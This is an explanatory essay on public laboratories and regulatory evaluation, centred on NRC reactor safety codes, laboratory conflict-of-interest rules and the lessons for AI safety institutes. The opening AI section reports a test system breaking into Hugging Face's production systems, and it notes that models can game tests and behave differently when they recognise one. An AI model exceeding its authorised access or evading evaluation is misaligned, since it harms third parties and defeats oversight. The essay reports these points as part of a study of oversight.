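# Public laboratories and the government's ability to evaluate frontier AI

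## Why regulators turn to public laboratories

Nuclear reactors, airliners and artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly come from firms that know far more about them than any regulator does. The firm designed the product, owns the test data and usually pays its engineers better than a government pays its own. The regulator must still decide whether to use its legal power to permit, restrict or penalise the product. Governments have often narrowed this gap in knowledge by giving the technical questions to a public laboratory, a government-owned or government-sponsored research body that can measure or test a technology itself rather than rely only on the maker's figures. In the United States, national laboratories have done this work for nuclear power, the space agency NASA for aviation, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for software. Since 2023, several governments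 have set up bodies to do similar work for AI.

In the summer of 2026, during a test of hacking ability, a system built on models from the AI company OpenAI found a security loophole and used it to break into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful*, Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it on its own, and OpenAI took another five days to trace it to the test. A regulator who wanted to know whether such tests were safe would have had to get evidence of the break-in from Hugging Face and records of the test from OpenAI.

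Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, treat this as a standing problem of all auditing. An auditor must obtain information that the firm controls, then verify what the firm claims. A disclosure law helps with the first task but much less with the second, because a regulator who receives ten thousand pages may still be unable to tell whether the calculation on page 4,000 is right. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that disclosure can in principle remove commercial secrecy around AI, but cannot close a widening gap between what AI systems can do and what their overseers can assess, especially when a system can game its tests. This gap is a reason to give governments the means to run their own tests, though those tests may have the same limits, since a public laboratory faces the same opaque system as everyone else.

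### Where the expertise can come from

Regulators can turn first to their own staff for expertise, since staff answer to nobody else and learn from each case. But few regulators have staff in every specialism, and fewer could justify keeping a wind tunnel or a reactor test rig for questions that come up once in ten years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose safety standards guide nuclear regulators worldwide, lists the usual reasons for seeking outside help in its guide GSG-12 (2018). These include an unexpected application, a one-off project, the need for a second opinion, and work so specialised or infrequent that a regulator may outsource it permanently.

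A regulator can also turn to a sister agency that already has the equipment, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has turned to NASA. Such an agency has no product to sell, but the regulator does not set its budget or priorities, and the help may end when the agency's mission changes.

National laboratories are more permanent. Most of the US Department of Energy's laboratories are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). A contractor runs each centre for a sponsoring agency and accepts limits on its outside work, partly so that the centre can handle confidential data without competing against the firms that supplied it. FFRDCs are now used well beyond nuclear research. For example, NIST has a partnership on AI centres with MITRE, a non-profit that operates FFRDCs.

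A laboratory's other work is often its weak point. A laboratory that depends on a funder with a stake in the industry, or that sells services to the industry, has an organisational conflict of interest, meaning that its other work or funders could bias its judgement. In a 2013 guide on outside experts, since replaced by GSG-12, the IAEA acknowledged that a regulator may find nobody free of such ties, because the few people who know a field already have links with the industry. It recommended watching the task closely and checking the advice for bias. This is a weaker safeguard than excluding experts who have conflicts, and it works only if the regulator knows enough to recognise bias in a technical report.

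Private assessors work for a fee, and the quality of their work can depend on who pays it. Stein and colleagues cite research on auditing to argue that private auditors do poor work when they share conflicts of interest with the firms they audit. Cost also limits what private assessors can do. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes EquiStamp, an AI evaluation company that received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for it.

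The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) claims that only governments can run evaluations on national security matters, because these require very sensitive knowledge. The request to EquiStamp shows that this claim is too strong. Still, a private assessor may have to buy knowledge on the open market that a security service already has.

The remaining option is delegation, in which the regulator authorises the firm's own employees to make some of the findings that approval requires. The FAA relies on it heavily. These employees know the product as well as anyone, but their employer has a strong interest in getting it approved.

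A government's choice among these seems to depend on the kind of risk. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, most of them American. Public bodies take a large part in designing airliner certification audits and in collecting and judging the evidence. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body assesses only the auditors. Public bodies did more of the work where failure could badly hurt third parties, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive or checking the firm's claims was expensive. Stein and colleagues think that advanced AI has all these features, so they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of models and leave much of the rest to private assessors under public oversight. Their study did not measure whether the audits found problems, so the pattern may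 reflect habit as much as good design.

### Measuring, advising and deciding

Suppose a company wants to run a reactor at higher power. A laboratory can calculate how hot the fuel would get in an accident. An adviser can tell the regulator whether that temperature leaves enough safety margin, given the uncertainty in the calculation. Only the regulator can grant permission, because it alone has the legal duty to decide and must answer for the outcome.

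The IAEA's 2013 guide says that outside experts do not replace the regulator, who makes the final decision, and that they should avoid even comments that a firm might take for regulatory demands. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation applies the same principle to foreign regulators. It may use their reviews as evidence, but it must reach its own judgement under UK law.

The reasons for the separation are practical as well as legal. A regulator that controls the measuring can steer it. GSG-12 therefore advises regulators to set clear limits on their own control over a dedicated support organisation, so that it can pursue an investigation until it has a definitive answer. The 2013 guide gave experts less protection over publication. It generally favoured making outside advice public, but told experts not to publish results without the regulator's consent, which would let a regulator withhold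 an unwelcome finding.

It is also risky for the same body to write a standard and check compliance with it, because no outside party with the relevant expertise can catch its mistakes. A 2026 proposal from the Federation of American Scientists raises this objection to US plans for classified testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

Outside technical work helps a regulator only if the regulator has enough expertise of its own to commission the work, judge it and act on it. The IAEA calls such a regulator an "intelligent customer". Under GSG-12, the regulator's staff should be able to identify a problem, decide whether it calls for outside help, supervise the work, and then understand, evaluate and use the advice. For a computer simulation, that means knowing what the program assumes, which experiments support it and which change of input would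 reverse the answer. Identifying the problem may be the hardest part, and a regulator that misses the problem will not commission the work.

People disagree about how much knowledge is enough. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish interactional expertise, which lets a person talk credibly with specialists, from contributory expertise, which lets a person do the specialists' work. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* applies this distinction to AI and concludes that regulators rely on interactional expertise, which becomes less adequate as systems become more opaque. The IAEA's customer needs expertise somewhere between the two. Its staff do not have to run the experiment, but they must be able to recognise a bad one, and probably few people learn to do that without having run some.

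### The agencies

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the regulator that licenses civilian reactors in the United States, and the FAA is the regulator that certifies aircraft and oversees airlines. NASA does aeronautics research as well as spaceflight and has no authority over aircraft makers. NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, develops measurement methods and standards.

The newer bodies are AI safety institutes, set up to test advanced AI and develop methods for doing so. The United Kingdom announced the first in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. According to the UK government's founding paper, the institute was needed because most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, and neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results. The same paper states that the institute is not a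 regulator and is not responsible for release decisions. Its American counterpart, part of NIST, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, according to its official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for AI.) The EU AI Office differs from both because it belongs to the European Commission, which has powers to enforce the EU's AI Act. Those powers start on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's briefing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

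In AI, firms still largely decide which risks to accept. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that no established mechanism exists for validating a developer's decision, before release, to accept a risk. Even a public institute that measures and advises well may have no regulator to advise.

There are other differences between AI and the older industries. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 studies, found that researchers often examine the NRC and the FAA as possible blueprints for AI oversight. But the researchers also point to the speed of AI progress, the intangibility of software and the dominance of private companies, whereas nuclear technology began under state control. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) likewise notes that government laboratories such as Los Alamos led the development of nuclear technology, while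 private companies now own almost 94 per cent of American computing capacity. The nuclear regulator inherited laboratories whose staff already understood reactors, while governments that want to test AI have had to hire staff and negotiate access.

Another advantage of airworthiness is broad agreement on what to measure, a point *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) makes while defending the comparison with aviation as useful, if imperfect. Inspectors can check an aircraft against a settled standard, but people still argue over what the standard for AI should be.

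### Terms used in AI testing

A model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that programmers wrote. Its weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run or alter the model, so many leading developers guard them closely.

Safeguards are measures that keep a model from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse, filtering its answers and closing the accounts of people who misuse it. A tester who has only the public version measures the model and its safeguards together. To learn what the model could do for someone who stole its weights, the tester needs a version without the safeguards.

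A system card is the document in which a developer reports how it trained and tested a model. Like the safety analysis that a reactor company submits with its application, it is often detailed but is always the company's own account. Pre-deployment evaluation is testing by the developer or outsiders before a model's public release. It may use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, or red-teaming, in which people or automated systems attack the model to find its weaknesses.

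The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that a red team's failure to find problems does not show that the risk is low, particularly if the team had little access or time. It also warns that models are increasingly likely to recognise a test and behave differently than they would in ordinary use, a difficulty that engineers testing reactor fuel do not face.

### Four questions for every case

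The questions below are about the arrangement between evaluator, firm and regulator, which can be sound even when the regulator decides wrongly. They apply equally to a reactor calculation, an aircraft instrument and a language model.

1. Did the evaluator get the access it needed? For a reactor this may mean the design data behind a safety calculation, and for a model a version without safeguards. The regulator's access and the laboratory's can differ. Under the IAEA's 2013 guide a firm could not withhold information that the regulator required, but the regulator had no automatic right to pass it to an outside expert.

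2. Could the evaluator produce a result that the firm did not control? Rerunning the firm's software on the firm's inputs mostly confirms that the software runs. An evaluator with its own test data, instruments or calculations can contradict the firm, provided that it is also free to report what it finds.

3. Did that result change a decision? The evidence might be a licence condition, a new rule, a redesign or a delayed release. Cause is often hard to establish, because firms also fix faults that they would have found anyway. A result that confirms the firm's figures can be valuable too, though it leaves less of a trace.

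4. Did the arrangement withstand pressure? The pressure may come from the firm, from politicians, or from a sponsor that wants the industry to grow. It may also take the form of a budget cut, which can close a test programme without anyone disputing a single result.

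## How national laboratories check reactor safety calculations

A company that wants to build a reactor in the United States, or run an existing one at higher power, must show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that the fuel would survive a range of accidents. Companies rely on computer simulations for this because they can't break a pipe in a working power station to see what happens. The NRC can check the results by running its own simulations, using software it paid national laboratories and other contractors to build. This kind of check is called a confirmatory analysis, meaning a regulator's own calculation or test of a result a firm has submitted.

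Much of the method grew out of the study of loss-of-coolant accidents, in which a large pipe breaks and the water that cools the reactor core escapes. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, at first at about 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's full power. The emergency core cooling system must then get water to the core before the cladding, the thin metal tube around the fuel, becomes too hot. Very hot cladding reacts with steam, which releases more heat and leaves the metal brittle. NRC regulations therefore limit the peak cladding temperature that a company may calculate for such an accident to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). They also limit oxidation to 17 per cent of the cladding at any point.

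### One review, step by step

The review starts with the applicant's own accident analysis. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, has applied to build a 300-megawatt BWRX-300 reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee. The NRC staff's *Safety Analyses* reviews the application's chapter on accidents. GE Vernova Hitachi designed the reactor, so TVA probably depends on that firm for many of the figures it submits.

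Staff then decide what, if anything, to recalculate. The NRC's *Independent Confirmatory Calculations* lists recalculation as one tool that staff may use. Staff can also run a sensitivity study, changing one assumption at a time to find out which assumptions matter most to safety and deserve the closest review.

To model the reactor, an analyst divides it into connected volumes for the vessel, pipes, pumps and steam generators. The analyst enters their dimensions and materials, the reactor's power and the conditions that trigger each safety system, mostly from the applicant's documents. For each volume, the program solves equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy in small steps of time. It treats water and steam separately, because they can move at different speeds and have different temperatures. For a short piece of cladding, the calculation comes down to a heat balance:

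rate of temperature rise = (heat from the fuel + heat from the reaction with steam − heat carried away by the coolant) ÷ heat capacity of the cladding

Physicists know quite well how much heat radioactive decay produces. It is much harder to calculate how much heat the emergency water carries away, because that depends on how much water reaches the fuel and whether it touches the metal or a film of steam keeps them apart.

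The analyst then simulates a pipe break and compares the highest cladding temperature with the applicant's figure and with the 2,200°F limit. Suppose the applicant calculated 2,050°F and the NRC's model gives 2,150°F. Both results are below the limit, but the 100-degree difference is two-thirds of the margin the applicant claimed. Staff would want to know whether it comes from different inputs, different physics or a mistake in one of the models.

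Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) send a company their questions about its safety analysis in formal requests for additional information. These questions can come from careful reading as well as from recalculation. The company can correct its analysis, supply more test data, accept a restriction or show that the NRC's model is wrong. Westinghouse, which makes reactors and fuel, accepted a restriction when it sought permission to leave fuel in reactors for longer. One concern was that heavily used fuel might break into fragments and escape from its cladding in an accident. While answering questions from NRC staff, Westinghouse changed its method so that fuel expected to produce more than 62 gigawatt-days of energy per tonne of uranium could go only at the edge of the core.

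Staff record their conclusions in a safety evaluation. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), an expert panel established by law, may then give the Commission a second opinion. In November 2026 the NRC announced a rule that focuses the committee's reviews on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. The announcement (*NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, Newsroom America, 2026) presented the rule as a way to meet faster licensing deadlines while keeping independent review. The committee will probably review fewer routine applications, so more will depend on the staff's own checks.

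### What the codes calculate

Nuclear engineers call these programs codes. Four of them cover most of the path from the fuel to a release of radioactive material.

| Code | What it calculates | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| SCALE | The behaviour of neutrons in the fuel, the heat from radioactive decay and the amount of each radioactive material | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Tennessee |
| FAST | The temperature, internal pressure and deformation of fuel rods, in normal use and in accidents | Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Washington State |
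| TRACE | The flow of water, steam and heat through the reactor during an accident, including the peak cladding temperature | The NRC's research office, with contractors |
| MELCOR | The course of an accident in which the core melts, and how much radioactive material escapes | Sandia National Laboratories, New Mexico |

Analysts use the results of one code as inputs to another. SCALE supplies the decay heat, and FAST supplies the condition of the fuel when the accident begins. PARCS, which Purdue University developed, calculates how the reactor's power changes over time and across the core. TRACE uses these results to simulate the accident. To study a core melt, analysts use MELCOR to estimate the release of radioactive material and another program to calculate the resulting radiation doses. An error in the fuel properties can therefore affect every later result.

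The NRC merged four separate codes, with designs dating from the 1970s, into TRACE because one modern code would cost less to maintain. Analysts also use TRACE to study conditions that couldn't be tested safely in an operating plant. In one study for the NRC, they combined TRACE with PARCS to simulate boiling-water reactors that fail to shut down when they should, and examined how operators' actions would affect the resulting power swings.

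Some NRC codes are also used outside the agency. According to the NRC's *Computer Codes*, plant owners use MACCS, which estimates the consequences of a radioactive release, when they apply to renew their licences. Another code, xLPR, estimates the chance that a pipe will rupture. The NRC developed it with the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund. Sharing a code saves money and gives more people a chance to find its errors, but it makes the NRC's check less independent when the applicant has used the same code.

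### Testing the codes

Developers test a code by comparing its predictions with experiments. The TRACE code had more than 500 test cases by 2013, according to the NRC's *Research Activities FY 2012–FY 2014* (2013). Some isolate a single effect, such as steam condensing in a pipe, while others reproduce the main parts of a whole plant. The tests range from a thousandth of full scale to full scale. This range matters because heat and steam behave differently in a small rig than in a large reactor. For instance, a small rig's metal walls hold more heat relative to the water inside.

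The NRC also commissioned Argonne National Laboratory to test experimentally whether the legal limits of 2,200°F and 17 per cent oxidation were sound, according to an NRC document on the programme. Even a code that predicted temperatures perfectly could not answer that question. A petition to the NRC asked it to replace both limits with a cap on the share of fuel rods that rupture, set at 1 per cent for a small break and 10 per cent for a large one, and cited practice in Germany.

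Another check is to have a second laboratory examine the first one's work. Sandia developed the MELCOR code, and the NRC hired Brookhaven National Laboratory to assess it. *Independent assessment of MELCOR as a severe accident thermal-hydraulic/source term analysis tool* summarises Brookhaven's programme, which covered every released version. Brookhaven's staff checked the software for errors and compared its results with those of more detailed codes and with experiments that had severely damaged reactor fuel. They also used it to simulate long accidents in both main types of American reactor. Brookhaven had less reason than Sandia to defend the code because it had not written it. However, both laboratories worked for the NRC and belonged to the Department of Energy, so the assessment was not independent of the developers' sponsors.

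Foreign regulators and laboratories also check the NRC's codes. In 1985 the NRC began sharing the codes it uses to simulate water and heat in reactors with about 14 countries, which contributed models and test results in return. A successor programme, CAMP, also collects money from its members. Members analysing an unusual reactor design found that RELAP5, one of the older codes, had errors in its values for the properties of water at very high pressures and temperatures. TRACE uses the same values, which matter for accidents in which an ordinary pressurised-water reactor fails to shut down. The NRC had no plans to license the unusual design, so its own staff might not have found the errors for some time.

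Partners can also save the NRC time. South Korean work on Canadian-style reactors let the agency begin analysing one such design, the ACR-700, before its developer formally applied for approval. Korean modelling of a water tank that changes its own flow rate during an accident later helped NRC staff model a similar tank in a Japanese design.

### The emergency cooling dispute

The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. In the 1960s utilities were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, and the AEC had to license them when the largest in operation produced around 200. The AEC had assumed that even if a core melted, the containment building around it would hold the radioactive material. In 1967 a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge concluded that the building might fail after a meltdown in a large reactor. Public safety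 would therefore depend on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested under realistic conditions.

Since the early 1960s, the AEC had been planning the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) facility in Idaho, where researchers would deliberately drain the coolant from a small nuclear reactor and measure what happened. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) blames the project's long delays on weak management, a change of design and reduced funding. The AEC also moved money from LOFT and other safety research to the fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it consumes. The AEC's chairman called the breeder a national priority. The regulatory staff and the advisory committee complained, but neither controlled the budget.

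In late 1970 and early 1971, Idaho researchers ran smaller experiments, called semiscale tests, to help design LOFT. They heated an imitation core electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break, and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure in the vessel kept the emergency water from reaching the core, and about 90 per cent of it ran out through the same break.

Nobody had predicted the test result, and this cast doubt on the methods that companies and the AEC used to calculate what would happen in a full-sized plant. The tests did not show that a real plant would fail, because the imitation core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and its water channels were quite different.

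Walker and Wellock, historians on the NRC's staff, report that the AEC tried to keep the test results from the public and withheld information about them from its congressional oversight committee. Utilities were demanding faster licensing at the time, and the AEC's chairman was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor. In June 1971, before an internal task force had finished its study, the AEC published interim criteria for emergency cooling. The criteria effectively limited how much heat a reactor could generate, which would force some plants to run at lower power.

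News of the tests came out anyway, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, called the criteria "operationally vague and meaningless". Other critics wanted the AEC to shut down the 11 plants then operating. Scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of the group's doubts but avoided the alarmist language. The regulatory staff replied that they had taken the tests into account and used cautious assumptions, and that the results did not show a basic flaw in existing designs.

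The AEC hoped that public hearings would settle the question for all plants at once. The hearings began in early 1972, took up 135 days over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Testimony exposed disagreements among the AEC's own experts about the value of the interim criteria, and the hearings damaged the agency's reputation more than its technical position. The final rule, issued in December 1973, lowered the limit on cladding temperature from 2,300°F to 2,200°F and made other changes that Walker and Wellock call small but important.

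The Idaho experiments produced an unwelcome result that no company controlled, as a public laboratory's work should. But the researchers worked for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had its own reasons to keep the result quiet. Their doubts could have an effect only after outside pressure had forced the AEC to hold hearings.

Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Critics had long said that the AEC should not both promote and regulate nuclear power, but the energy crisis was the immediate cause. Nixon asked for a new agency to concentrate on licensing plants, presumably to license them faster. The NRC took over regulation in January 1975, and the act gave it a research office so that it would not have to depend on research by the agency promoting nuclear power. The laboratories went to the new Energy Research and Development Administration, so a possible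 conflict of interest remained.

In 2013 the NRC's research office had about 240 staff and typically spent around $50 million a year on contracts. The needs of the agency's regulatory offices drove more than three-quarters of its work. This ties research to regulatory decisions, but the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned in its *Review and Evaluation of the NRC Safety Research Program* (2012) that the NRC might end a project once it had answered the immediate question, before anyone understood the problem in depth.

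LOFT ran its first loss-of-coolant test with a nuclear core in December 1978, five years after the rule it should have informed. The cladding stayed cooler than the 1973 rule's cautious methods would have predicted. In 1988 the NRC began to accept more realistic calculations if companies also accounted for the uncertainty in them.

### When a check changes a decision

The semiscale tests led to new requirements for the whole industry. It is harder to find a single application where the NRC's own calculation clearly changed the outcome, partly because a company can revise its submission before the staff decide. A problem with Westinghouse's calculations between 2009 and 2012 comes close.

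Uranium fuel conducts heat less well the longer it stays in a reactor. A computer code that ignores this underestimates how hot the fuel is at the start of an accident, and therefore how much heat would pass into the cladding once the cooling water was gone. In 2009 the NRC warned companies that the peak cladding temperatures they had calculated might be too low for this reason.

In December 2011 Westinghouse told the NRC that the effect could raise the peak at one plant by more than 100°F, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC requests fuel performance info from 11 nuclear plants*. The agency alerted the industry again that month. NRC regulations treat an error of more than 50°F as significant. On 16 February 2012 the NRC wrote to the plants that used Westinghouse's method and had calculated peaks above 2,000°F. It required them to report the effect of the error, so that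 staff could decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke their licences. A plant with a calculated peak of 2,120°F, for example, would exceed the legal limit if its figure rose by 100 degrees.

The NRC's action changed what 11 plants had to prove, but the figure of 100 degrees came from Westinghouse's own analysis. The NRC contributed the specialist knowledge behind the 2009 warning and the legal power to demand answers. Westinghouse submitted its report more than two years after the warning, and even then an NRC official, Eric Leeds, said the company needed to do more to correct its codes. A regulator without fuel specialists would probably have accepted the original figures, which were all below the limit.

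### Where the data run out

A confirmatory analysis is only partly independent of the company that designed the reactor. The NRC can write its own equations, but it gets most of its facts about a particular reactor from that company. If the company reports the wrong dimensions for a valve or the wrong strength for an alloy, the NRC may put the same mistake into its own model, and the two results will agree.

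New fuels make this problem worse. Several companies are developing fuels that should withstand accidents for longer, for instance by coating the cladding with chromium. The NRC expects codes for these fuels to be based on less data, which would make their results less certain and could reduce the margin within which a plant may operate. For its FAST code, the agency took the properties of some new materials from published research and sought more data from the Department of Energy, the Electric Power Research Institute and the fuel makers. The NRC considers confirmatory calculations critical to judging these fuels, but a shortage of data weakens its calculations as well as the companies', and a second calculation cannot replace missing experiments.

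Experiments are also becoming harder to arrange. In its 2012 review, the advisory committee warned that the use of simulation was growing without enough suitable experiments to test it, while the number of American test facilities available to the NRC continued to fall. It recommended using foreign facilities more and posting younger staff there, since they might otherwise never learn to run an experiment. The NRC has turned to foreign experiments for MELCOR, whose developers are testing its model of an iron-based cladding against experiments led by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany. But foreign facilities can close too. In 2018, Norway shut its Halden reactor, a main source of data on how fuel behaves over time.

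The NuScale reactor, a small American design that circulates its cooling water without pumps, had no operating history for the NRC to draw on in its review. The NRC's research staff examined whether steam condensing inside the reactor could cause sudden surges of water. They took the temperature difference between the rising and falling water from a TRACE simulation, calculated how quickly steam would condense and shrink, and converted the result into a flow rate. They concluded that the surges might cause short pulses of power but would not damage the fuel.

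A related problem, the loss of boron from some of the cooling water, was harder to settle. Boron absorbs neutrons and helps control the chain reaction. When the water boils, most of the boron stays behind, so the steam can condense and collect elsewhere as water with very little boron. If that water then flows into the core, the reactor's power can rise sharply. NuScale presented design changes to the advisory committee in June 2020. *Evaluation of NuScale Post ECCS Actuation*, a critique on the NRC's website, argued that the changes were inadequate, that the modelling was deficient and that core damage was the most likely result in some situations.

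The advisory committee disagreed with this bleak view and concluded that the NRC should approve the design. But World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review* reports that the committee also asked to review several unfinished items later, including the performance of the emergency cooling valves and a way to recover safely after boron dilution. The disagreement could not be tested on a full-sized NuScale reactor because none existed.

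Government demonstration reactors may supply some of the missing evidence. In October 2026 the NRC completed a rule that lets companies support commercial applications with analyses and test data from Department of Energy or Department of War reactor projects, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. A company can use the measurements almost directly if it builds a copy of the demonstration reactor, but a much larger version will raise the same problem of scale that made the semiscale tests hard to interpret.

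## When the regulator's laboratory also works for the industry's promoter

The Department of Energy promotes nuclear power, and it also owns the laboratories that the NRC pays to check reactor safety. When Congress separated nuclear regulation from promotion in 1974, it left the laboratories with the promoter. The NRC remains a large customer of the laboratories. In July 2009 it had 186 agreements with them, worth about $365 million.

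The laboratories also work with reactor companies. *NRIC Adds 13 Projects to Nuclear Energy Launch Pad* (Patel, 2026) reports that a department centre at Idaho National Laboratory took on 13 projects from 12 companies in August 2026. One Idaho engineer might help a company develop a reactor, and a colleague might later help the NRC judge it. This can cause trouble even if both are honest, because people tend to trust methods that they or their colleagues developed, and a laboratory that embarrasses a client may lose the next contract.

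### The conflict rules

Section 170A of the Atomic Energy Act, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires anyone who wants to do research or evaluation for the NRC to disclose possible conflicts of interest. Before signing a contract, the NRC must find that a conflict is unlikely or that the contract's conditions avoid it. If it can't, it may still sign if the contract serves the national interest and includes conditions that reduce the conflict. In 2005, Congress added a looser exception for the Department of Energy and the operators of its laboratories. The NRC may hire them even when it cannot reduce the conflict, provided it has "adequate justification".

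Under Management Directive 11.7 (NRC, 2017), a laboratory that proposes a project must list its other work in the same technical area, usually going back five years and including planned work, with the dates and the money involved. An NRC project manager compares the list with other sources, such as published papers and colleagues' knowledge, and records why the other work does or does not create a conflict.

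According to the directive, the hardest conflict to fix is "impaired objectivity", in which a laboratory in effect judges its own work. In one of the directive's examples, a laboratory reviews an accident code it wrote. The NRC would have had this problem if it had asked Sandia, which wrote MELCOR, to assess the code instead of hiring Brookhaven. In another example, a laboratory helps inspect maintenance at ten power stations while it develops a maintenance programme for the utilities' research institute.

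The NRC can ask the laboratory to give up the conflicting work or transfer it elsewhere, or it can move its own project to another laboratory. The directive does not prescribe separate teams for the NRC and the reactor company, but a laboratory could offer them in the signed mitigation plan that the NRC may request. Separate teams would still share a director and a budget, which is a good reason to follow the directive's other suggestion and have someone without a conflict review the results.

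The NRC's executive director for operations, its most senior official below the commissioners, can waive the rules if only a laboratory with a conflict can do vital work. The directive reserves waivers for "extraordinary circumstances". The office that wants the work must explain how the conflict might bias the results and why no alternative will do. The executive director must notify the commissioners, and the justification normally goes into the NRC's public document system.

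### The search for alternatives

In the late 1990s the NRC expected more of these conflicts. It was running a trial of regulating some Department of Energy sites, and the department, which owned the laboratories, could have become one of its licensees. The laboratories were also selling more work to industry. NRC staff therefore investigated whether the agency could manage without the laboratories. Travers (1999) reported the results to the commissioners in a staff paper, *Organizational Conflict of Interest Regarding Department of Energy Laboratories* (SECY-99-043).

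The staff identified 28 technical areas in which the laboratories might have conflicts of interest and advertised for other organisations that could do the work. Seventy-two companies and universities replied. The staff found capable alternatives in 24 areas but none in digital instrumentation and control, fire protection, radiation damage or fuel behaviour. The NRC had relied on expertise in fuel behaviour when it warned in 2009 that companies might be underestimating cladding temperatures.

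In 23 of the 24 areas, at least some of the alternatives had potential conflicts of their own, and in seven areas all of them did. For criticality safety, the prevention of accidental chain reactions, the staff thought every company that replied could do the work. But each had a significant potential conflict because it had worked extensively at the department's nuclear sites. Travers noted that a closer look at a particular project might show no real conflict.

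The survey helps explain why waivers persist. Apart from the NRC, the main customers for expertise in irradiated fuel are the Department of Energy and the nuclear industry, so most experts have probably worked for one of them. Some tests also need shielded facilities that few organisations own. The NRC had its own research centre, an FFRDC called the Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses. The centre had taken on a review of spent fuel when the proposed laboratory had a significant conflict, but its charter limited the work it could accept. The staff recommended keeping the waiver process and expanding the centre only if necessary.

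All five commissioners approved. In NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999), Commissioner Dicus warned that frequent waivers "may degrade the credibility" of the conflict policy and appear to hold the department to a lower standard. She wanted staff to report any noticeable increase in waivers and, if one occurred, to propose a change in the law. Commissioners Diaz and Merrifield agreed, although Merrifield thought the impression of a lower standard would be false.

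The 2005 exception gave the NRC the kind of flexibility the commissioners had discussed. It did less to address Dicus's concern about credibility, because a legal exception does not make a laboratory more impartial.

### What the Inspector General found

The NRC's Office of the Inspector General, its internal watchdog, later checked how the rules worked in practice. Its *Audit of NRC's Management of Agreements with Department of Energy Laboratories* (2010) examined a random sample of 37 of the 186 agreements. In 35 files, the auditors found evidence that staff had addressed possible conflicts. Of the remaining two, one lacked the laboratory's answer to the standard question about conflicts, and the other lacked the laboratory's proposal. Six agreements involved a potential conflict, and three of those had waivers. The auditors concluded that the NRC was following its conflict rules.

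Three waivers in 37 agreements would imply about 15 in all 186. The sample is too small for a firm estimate, but 15 would be a lot for waivers meant for extraordinary circumstances. The auditors also checked only whether officials had followed the procedure and did not examine whether a laboratory's other work had affected its technical results.

The auditors were more critical of the NRC's reasons for choosing the laboratories. Of 38 written justifications, they judged 20 weak or inadequate, and 32 gave no sign that staff had considered a commercial firm. In some, staff argued that the work required confidential company data, although companies routinely share such data under confidentiality agreements. The auditors also described 18 kinds of work to executives at a private research organisation. The NRC had given this work to the laboratories because of their "unique abilities", but the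 executives said their organisation could do 12 of the 18. The auditors acknowledged that this did not prove the organisation could do the work.

These gaps also matter for waivers, because a waiver depends on the claim that nobody else can do the work, and the NRC cannot know this without looking for alternatives. Nearly 80 per cent of the agreements had also gone ahead without an independent review of the justification, because they cost less than $1 million. The Inspector General recommended market research and independent review for all of them. The 2017 directive requires managers to research the market and gives the contracts division a say in whether a laboratory is the right choice.

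### The Energy Department's larger role

In 2025 the Trump administration gave the Department of Energy a bigger part in deciding which reactors are safe. Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), signed on 23 May, gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and requires it to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power as well as safety. It also calls for a faster route for designs that the Department of Energy or the military has tested successfully. For these designs, the NRC is to review only the new risks that commercial use might create, "rather than revisiting risks" that they have already addressed.

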